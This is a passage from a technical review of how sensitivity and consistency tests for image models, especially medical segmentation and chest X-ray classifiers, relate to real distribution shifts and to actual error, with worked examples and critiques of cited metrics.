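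Rahman and colleagues combine the two approaches by dividing the length of the equivariance gap by the size of the gradient and the size of the image. The ratio compares how much a model reacts to rotation with how much it could react to other changes. But the ratio improves if a model becomes more sensitive to noise without becoming less sensitive to rotation.

### Consistent and wrong

A classifier that labels every picture "heart" has a consistency of 100%, an invariance error of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 0. A segmentation model that never marks anything scores equally well, which is why empty masks produce flat curves in misas. A model that always draws the same circle in the middle of the frame passes every rotation and brightness test, and its fault shows only when the image is shifted, zoomed or cropped.

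Models that do look at the picture can be consistently wrong. ResNet-101 was consistent on 90.6% of shifted pairs but correct on only 77.7% of images. If it is about as accurate on shifted images, it gave the same wrong label twice for at least 12.9% of images, more than half of its errors. A consistency test also doesn't lower the score of a heart model that always draws the muscle two pixels too thick or always swaps the two ventricles. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) proves that adding any equivariant function to a model leaves one form of the equivariance error unchanged. The added function can be a mistake of any size, as long as it turns with the image.

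Inconsistency, on the other hand, is proof of error. If two copies of an image have the same correct label and the model gives them different ones, at least one is wrong. Averaged over the copies,

error rate ≥ (1 − consistency) / 2.

For ResNet-101 this gives a minimum error rate of 4.7%, far below the actual 22.3%. Outlines have a similar minimum, because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality. If two outlines differ by 0.256 after one is turned back, their differences from the correct outline must average at least 0.128, apart from rounding.

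More consistent classifiers tend to be more accurate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested 150 ImageNet models on images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Their measure, effective invariance, is √(p × p′) if the model gives the original and rotated images the same label, with probabilities p and p′, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with accuracy was roughly 0.9, both on ordinary photographs and on harder collections such as sketches. A measure that only compared the two sets of probabilities correlated well with accuracy on ordinary photographs but hardly at all on the harder collections, because models are unsure about hard images and two unsure predictions have similar probabilities.

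This correlation holds among models that developers built mainly to be accurate. Deng and colleagues warn that it may not hold for networks designed to be invariant, and there are already exceptions. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes a network that is 100% consistent under shifts but lost 1.08% in accuracy. Rahman and colleagues tested a method in which a second network first turns each picture to a standard orientation. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the method cut the invariance error from 0.594 to 0.191, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.9%. Even on rotated pictures, accuracy was 72.1% with the method and 73.7% without it. They also tested models that predict where pedestrians will walk, and one with an equivariance error of 0 predicted worse than the ordinary model in four of five scenes.

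### When the output ought to change

Some transformations change the correct answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that still labels it 6 is consistent but wrong. If a black square covers the heart in a scan, the correct outline is empty. Comparing the new outline with the original would give a score of 0 to a model that correctly draws nothing and a perfect score to one that still draws the original outline.

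The equivariance formula can handle a square that covers the heart if the researcher also erases the part of the mask under the square. Consistency tests normally can't identify errors, but this one can, because the heart is gone and every pixel marked as heart is therefore wrong. No expert has to outline the heart, since a rough box around it is enough to place the square. The share of images in which the model still marks a heart is a real error rate, and the model that always draws a circle fails every time. The model that never marks anything passes, but its errors show up on the original scans if all of them are known to contain a heart.

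Blur is harder to judge, because a small tumour fades gradually and there may be no clear point where the model should stop marking it.

Real scans can also lack the structure that a model is trained to find. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained networks to outline brain tumours in scans of 1,351 patients. In 33 patients, no part of the tumour appeared brighter after the injection of a contrast agent, but the model still tended to mark a small region as brighter. If it made the same error in every rotated copy of a scan, it would still get a perfect consistency score.

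### Comparing with other patients' outlines

In October 2026, Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MID*, proposed to judge a batch of outlines with reference masks from other patients. They check whether the model's pairs of image and mask look, as a group, like pairs in which a person drew the mask. It works like this:

1. Feed each image and each mask through MedSigLIP, a network trained on medical pictures, which turns each into a list of numbers.
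2. Join the two lists and compress them to 128 numbers.
3. Do this for the reference pairs (P) and for the model's pairs (Q), and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each group.
4. Compute the distance between the groups:

MID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2 (Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½ ).

If each pair were described by one number instead of 128, the measure would be (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where μ and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation. It therefore grows when the groups differ in their average or spread. A model that gives every scan the same mask would score badly on this measure, though not in a consistency test.

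Marcianò and colleagues tested how well MID tracks true error by damaging correct masks of 56 structures in five ways, such as shrinking them or removing slices, at three levels of severity. Over the 840 combinations, the rank correlation between MID and the Dice score was −0.55 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to −0.49), where −1 would be perfect. With HD95, the distance within which 95% of boundary errors fall, it was 0.72. The correlation with Dice was strongest for shrunken masks (−0.65) and weakest for missing slices (−0.42). The same distance computed without the images reached −0.47, so much of the signal came from the masks alone.

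For outlines that real models produced from CT scans, the correlation was −0.45. MID also ranked three blood-vessel models correctly, with values of 0.0035, 0.0091 and 0.026 for Dice scores of 0.83, 0.74 and 0.65. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six.

These correlations are too weak for judging small differences between models. The absolute values are also hard to use, because they vary about tenfold between organs and small samples inflate them. In one comparison, MID averaged 1.85 with 10 samples and 0.30 with 1,000. Empty outlines are a problem here too. The calculation includes only structures that appear in a mask, so it ignores patients in whom the model misses an organ completely.

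In sensitivity analysis, MID could also rise just because the transformed images look less like the reference images, even if the outlines stay perfect. Marcianò and colleagues added ghosting, noise and motion to prostate scans, and MID rose at every step as the Dice score fell. But their reference scans were clean, so some of that rise may have come from the change in the images rather than from worse outlines. Applying the same damage to the reference images, whose masks are known, would be a fairer comparison.

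### Disagreement between networks

Shet and colleagues' study, from August 2026, compares several networks on the same scan. They trained three copies of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on the same patients but with different random starting points. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that the networks give a voxel (a pixel in a 3D scan) of being tumour, and P̄ is their mean, the disagreement is

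D = ( (P₁ − P̄)² + (P₂ − P̄)² + (P₃ − P̄)² ) / 3.

They compared it with the uncertainty of a single network, which is 1 minus the probability of the network's answer. The test used scans from 271 patients whose data had not been used to train any of the networks. The scans had four kinds of artificial damage: noise, blur, uneven brightness across the scan, and a change in the brightness scale.

Under severe uneven brightness, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882, so its distance from a perfect score grew by 18%. Its own uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while the disagreement rose by about 23%, and by about 31% under severe blur. Disagreement is clearly the better warning that scan quality has dropped, and its rise roughly matches the growth in error.

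It was less good at showing where the errors are. Shet and colleagues found that a wrongly labelled voxel had higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one about 87% of the time on clean scans and 86% on damaged ones, compared with 50% by chance. The rise in disagreement is also an average over all patients, so it doesn't show whether disagreement is higher for the patients with the worst outlines.

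Disagreement measures consistency between networks instead of between versions of an image. Like other consistency measures, it can't detect a mistake that is repeated every time, and three networks trained on the same patients can all make the same mistake. This matters for tumours because the models missed small separate lesions more often than they marked ones that weren't there.

The artificial damage was also mild compared with a change of patients. A related group of five networks had average Dice scores 0.05 to 0.095 lower on the contest's official validation scans than in the internal test. That drop is about three to five times the largest one under artificial damage, though the two setups differ. Much of it came from missed small lesions, and Shet and colleagues could not test whether disagreement would have flagged the affected patients.

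## What a sensitivity score predicts and what it explains

Researchers often use artificial damage to represent real variation. Basu, for example, matched each alteration of the spleen scans to something that happens in hospitals. Blur represented differences in sharpness between scanners, added noise represented noise in the detector, and lower resolution represented mismatched scan settings. A model that passes such a test may still fail on another hospital's scans. The most thorough work on whether the results apply to real variation has used photographs.

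### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on artificial changes, including 38 kinds of corruption, and on several collections of unedited pictures. Researchers had built one collection, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. The classifiers did worse on it than on the original, although people do about equally well on both.

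The group wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the original photographs to 75% on new ones, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the new photographs, though it loses almost three times as much. They therefore took 78 ordinary models, trained without any special method for robustness, and fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs, β(x), from its accuracy on the original ones, x:

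log-odds of β(x) = a + b × log-odds of x.

The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below this line:

ρ(f) = accuracy on new images − β( accuracy on original images ).

Suppose the line predicts 70% for models that start at 80%, and 81% for those that start at 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −5.

For ImageNetV2, the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on the new photographs fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), so ordinary accuracy is enough to predict how such a model will do on them. A sensitivity score would add to that prediction only if it predicted a model's distance from the line, called its effective robustness, and it hardly did. Among the other models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts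 for about 6% of the variance. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new collections better than others, but none did so consistently. Training on brightened or blurred pictures didn't give models much effective robustness on the new collections either. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several of them, and even that was unreliable. A network trained on 11,000 classes of image had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images had -0.23 points.

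A poor model can have high effective robustness, just as it can have a small drop. In a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line. Yet the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues call this comparison relative robustness, and count a training method as useful only if it improves both effective and relative robustness.

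### Replies with better-chosen corruptions

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* argues that the problem lies partly in the choice of corruptions. Its authors sorted 40 corruptions into six families by how much training on one helped with another, then built tests with three corruptions from each family. They compared 21 models' accuracy drops on these tests with their drops on five collections of real images. The average correlation was 0.748, against 0.702 for ImageNet-C. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation, at 0.857 against 0.785.

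That 0.857 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and the same ImageNetV2. I expect the difference is mainly because the two studies measured different things.

Taori and colleagues corrected for accuracy on clean images, whereas the reply compared raw drops in accuracy. The reply describes its models as having comparable clean accuracy, but they range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on extra data. If more accurate models lose less on both kinds of test, their drops will correlate even if the corruption tests add no information beyond clean accuracy.

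The same doubt applies to a more recent study of segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the models' scores on street scenes under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.759. They conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis and the conclusion.

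These are correlations between scores, not between drops, and an invented example shows how much that can matter.

| Model | Clean images | Artificial corruption | Real bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | 72 |

The scores in the last two columns have a correlation of 1, but the drops in score have a correlation of −1. The models lose 8, 10 and 12 points under the artificial corruption and 12, 10 and 8 in real weather, so the model most sensitive to the corruption is the least sensitive to the weather. A high correlation between scores is enough to choose the best model, though the clean scores might have led to the same choice.

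Scores on artificial snow correlated well with scores in real snow (0.867), even though the two look different to a person. Artificial fog predicted scores in real fog poorly (0.349), and artificial frost predicted them better (0.680). Brightness correlated only weakly with night scenes (0.270), which is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. A transformation's name, or its resemblance to a real condition, is therefore weak evidence that it will predict scores in that condition.

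Rankings can also change between artificial and real tests. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning, and by distillation, in which a network learns from another one. The three ranked differently on ImageNet-C, an artificial test, than on real image collections. On ImageNet-C, the distilled networks scored 0.71, the one trained from scratch 0.72 and the fine-tuned one 0.75. This is only tentative evidence, because the comparison included just one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch.

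### Other scanners and other hospitals

In medicine, real shifts can be large. Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, trained a network to rate how far part of the temporal lobe had shrunk, a sign used in diagnosing dementia. They had 3,117 brain scans from research projects and memory clinics, all rated by a neuroradiologist. The network did well on scans made with protocols similar to those in its training data, but substantially worse on scans from clinics where the contrast between tissues looked different. Training on scans from more machines and protocols improved the results.

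An ordinary contrast test might not have predicted this failure. Such a test gives all pixels of the same brightness the same new brightness, but a different MRI protocol can darken only one of two tissues that were equally bright before.

The outlines that software draws also vary between real scans. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) compares outlines from repeated brain scans, which tests consistency under a real change of scan instead of an artificial transformation. In one collection, the Dice scores ranged from 0.677 for the nucleus accumbens to 0.868 for the much larger thalamus. In another, they ranged from 0.803 to 0.909.

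The most direct comparison of artificial and real shifts comes from Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained 18 classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, half on images from Philips machines and half on images from another make, IDC. Then they tested each classifier in three ways:

1. On real X-rays from the other make, with the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases.
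2. On X-rays from its own make after a simple change in gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur.
3. On X-rays from its own make that a generative model had redrawn as if the other machine had taken them.

The generative model had learned how the make of an X-ray machine affects the image by training on images from both makes. It redraws an X-ray by encoding the image, replacing the machine's make, and decoding the result, which should leave the patient's anatomy mostly unchanged.

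The classifiers got worse when they moved to Philips images and better when they moved to IDC images. The simple changes underestimated the loss and missed the gain. Sharpening, the best of the simple changes, had a correlation of 0.30 with the real change in performance across all 18 classifiers, while the redrawn images reached 0.93.

However, most of that 0.93 may come from getting two directions right. If nine classifiers improve and nine get worse, any method that predicts this will produce two separate clumps of points and a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which Stammel and colleagues also report, makes this easier to check. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, and in 81 of them one classifier improves and the other gets worse. A method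 that gets all 81 right and is no better than chance on the rest would have a τ of 81 / 153, or 0.53. The τ for the redrawn images was 0.49, so they seem to predict which change of machine makes classifiers worse, but not which classifier it affects most.

The method also did less well on breast X-rays. It predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, especially for one scanner, where its average error (0.031) was hardly smaller than that of a simple gamma change (0.033). The method can only test a model for a machine if pictures from that machine exist, because the generative model has to learn from them, but nobody has to diagnose those pictures.

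Simulating a specific fault doesn't guarantee realism either. *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* (2025) tests software that repairs scans of moving patients, using both real and simulated motion. In five severe examples, the simulated scans were at least as damaged as the real ones before the repair. Afterwards the simulated scans looked clean, but the real ones still had visible ripples. Testing on simulated motion alone would have overstated how well the software works.

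### Differences between groups of people

Testing differences of race or gender with misas would require a model that can add them to an image. Stammel and colleagues built one for sex. Their generative model redraws a man's chest X-ray as if the hospital had recorded the patient as female, or the reverse. The resulting changes in performance correlated at 0.85 with those on real patients of the other sex, compared with about 0.47 for the best simple changes. Here τ was 0.70, more than the two directions alone could produce, so the redrawn images gave some information about which classifiers lose the most performance.

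Nobody can check an X-ray redrawn as the other sex against a real one, because no such X-ray of the patient exists. The generative model also learns everything that tends to differ between images of men and women, which can include how staff took the picture. Stammel and colleagues therefore say the test measures sensitivity to variation associated with recorded sex, not to biological sex. A test for race would have the same problem. The photograph studies don't help here, because Taori and colleagues did not test shifts between demographic groups.

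### Knowing that a model fails and knowing why

Even a score that predicted failure perfectly might not explain it. Suppose two models that segment the heart each lose 0.2 on the Dice scale when the image is rotated by 20 degrees. One has learned where in the frame the heart usually is. The other works wherever the heart is but has learned to recognize only upright edges. Their scores are the same, but the first model needs training images with the heart in other places, and the second needs images with tilted hearts. Ankenbrand and colleagues concede that turning their curves into concrete steps for improving a model may not be straightforward.

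The two case studies did find causes, the file format in one and reliance on position in the other, but in both the pictures were more informative than the scores. After a half turn, a model gets a Dice score of 0 whether it marks nothing or marks a heart on the wrong side, and only the second result points to position as the cause.

Testing more transformations can help separate possible causes. A rotation moves the heart, tilts its edges, slightly blurs the picture and empties the corners. A researcher can shift the image without turning it, which changes only the position, or turn it by 20 degrees and back, which leaves mostly the blur. If the shift alone lowers the score as much as the rotation did, position is the likely cause. Separate scores for well-chosen transformations can therefore support an explanation, but an average such as the mean corruption error hides the differences on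 which the explanation is based.

A fall in the score also doesn't always mean that the model relied on whatever the transformation changed. For example, the fine-tuned heart model failed when a spike put a herringbone pattern over the scan, probably because the pattern was so unlike anything in the training images that the network's usual features stopped working.

### Importance by spatial frequency

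In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) object that single numbers such as the mean corruption error can't be used to explain why some models are more robust than others. To try to explain this, their method, I-ASIDE, measures how much a classifier relies on coarse and fine patterns in an image.

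Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad to fine. In natural photographs the broad stripes are much stronger, while white noise adds the same energy to stripes of every width. If stripes ten times finer have a hundredth of the energy, their signal-to-noise ratio is a hundred times lower. A classifier that relies on fine detail should therefore be more sensitive to noise.

I-ASIDE works like this:

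1. Divide the stripes into eight bands, from the broadest to the finest.
2. For each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of bands, remove all the other bands from every image and run the classifier.
3. Give each combination u the value v(u), the average log-probability of the correct label with only those bands present, minus the average with none.
4. Calculate each band's Shapley value from these 256 values.
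5. Subtract the smallest of the eight values from all of them and divide by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

With 200 images, this takes 51,200 runs per classifier and produces a profile of eight shares. Only untrained networks had nearly flat profiles. Vision transformers relied more on broad patterns than most convolutional networks did, which would explain why they tend to be more robust. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, came close to the transformers.

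In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained three networks on photographs of objects and replaced between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the flatter the profiles became. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models because the researchers changed only the labels. It doesn't show why random labels flatten the profiles.

Luo and colleagues also condense the profile into a single spectral robustness score. They weight the broadest band by 1, the next by 0.75, the third by 0.75² and so on, and the score depends on how far the weighted sum is from that of a flat profile. The score correlates with the mean corruption error, but this is partly because they chose 0.75 to give the best correlation with robustness.

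Another flaw in the formula is that it takes the absolute value of the distance. A model that used only the broadest band would score 0.52, one with a flat profile would score 0, and one that used only the finest band would score 0.30. The finest-band model would therefore rank as more robust than the flat one, although the theory predicts the opposite. The profile of eight shares doesn't have this problem.

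The explanation covers only one aspect of robustness. Luo and colleagues point out that attacks on the broad patterns can also fool networks. Rotation and mirroring leave the widths of the stripes almost unchanged, so the profile does little to explain why a heart model fails on a mirrored scan. Pictures with missing bands are also unfamiliar to the classifier, much like scans with a herringbone pattern, so it is harder to tell whether the classifier fails because it relies on the missing band or because the picture is unusual.

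### Sensitivity as a trace of training

A simpler explanation for many sensitivity curves is that the model was trained on some transformations and not others. Ankenbrand and colleagues expected a link between training and sensitivity but did not test it. The overlap scores of Laugros and colleagues provide a test, because they were computed from networks that differed only in which corruption was used in training.

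The benefit of training on one transformation tends to stay within its family of similar transformations. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* compared 21 trained models and found that their performance drops under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same family and 0.10 when they came from different families. A model trained on noisy images may therefore look robust in a test made up mostly of noise corruptions and still be sensitive to changes in colour.

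Factors other than augmentation also affect a model's sensitivity. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, trained several kinds of network on the same CT scans and tested them with simulated noise, patient motion and metal implants. Robustness depended greatly on the network's design and on how the scans were prepared. One of the preparations they compared was augmentation, but another only limited the brightness range to that of the liver and its surroundings.

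Training on a transformation doesn't always remove the sensitivity to it either. In *WHITE-Net*, Cathala, Roduit and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline small lesions in the brain's white matter. Their augmentations included motion, spikes, changes in gamma and coarser resolution along one axis. In their robustness tests, motion and coarser resolution still did the most harm, while gamma and spikes did little. The heart model, which was trained without spikes, failed on nearly all of them. Training on spikes may therefore well explain the tolerance to them, but exposure during training can't fully explain the result for motion.

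Sensitivity scores are weaker predictions when the model was trained on the same kinds of changes that the test uses. Stammel and colleagues trained their classifiers with changes in colour, blur and geometry, as most developers do, and they warn that testing with the same simple changes can overestimate robustness. A flat curve for brightness may only mean that the developer brightened the training images, and the model may still fail on images from a new scanner. Similarly, training on blurred photographs gave little effective robustness on new collections.

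Training on artificial changes can still help with real images if the artificial changes are close enough to the real ones. *AI in motion* trained networks to outline leg bones and tested them on scans of 20 people with real motion artefacts. Outline quality depended on the augmentation strategy, even though the simulated artefacts were the same in every slice and the real ones varied. For photographs, *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and original images improved its accuracy on a dataset of real shifted images, without a significant loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

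A developer who controls the training can find out how much of a low sensitivity score comes from training on the tested transformations. They can train the same network twice, once with a family of transformations and once without it, then test both versions on that family and on real scans from other hospitals. If the first version does better only on the transformed images, its lower sensitivity is a result of that training and is little evidence of how it will perform at other hospitals. Users of a finished model can't retrain it, but they can ask which augmentations the developer used and give more weight to results on transformations that were not among them.
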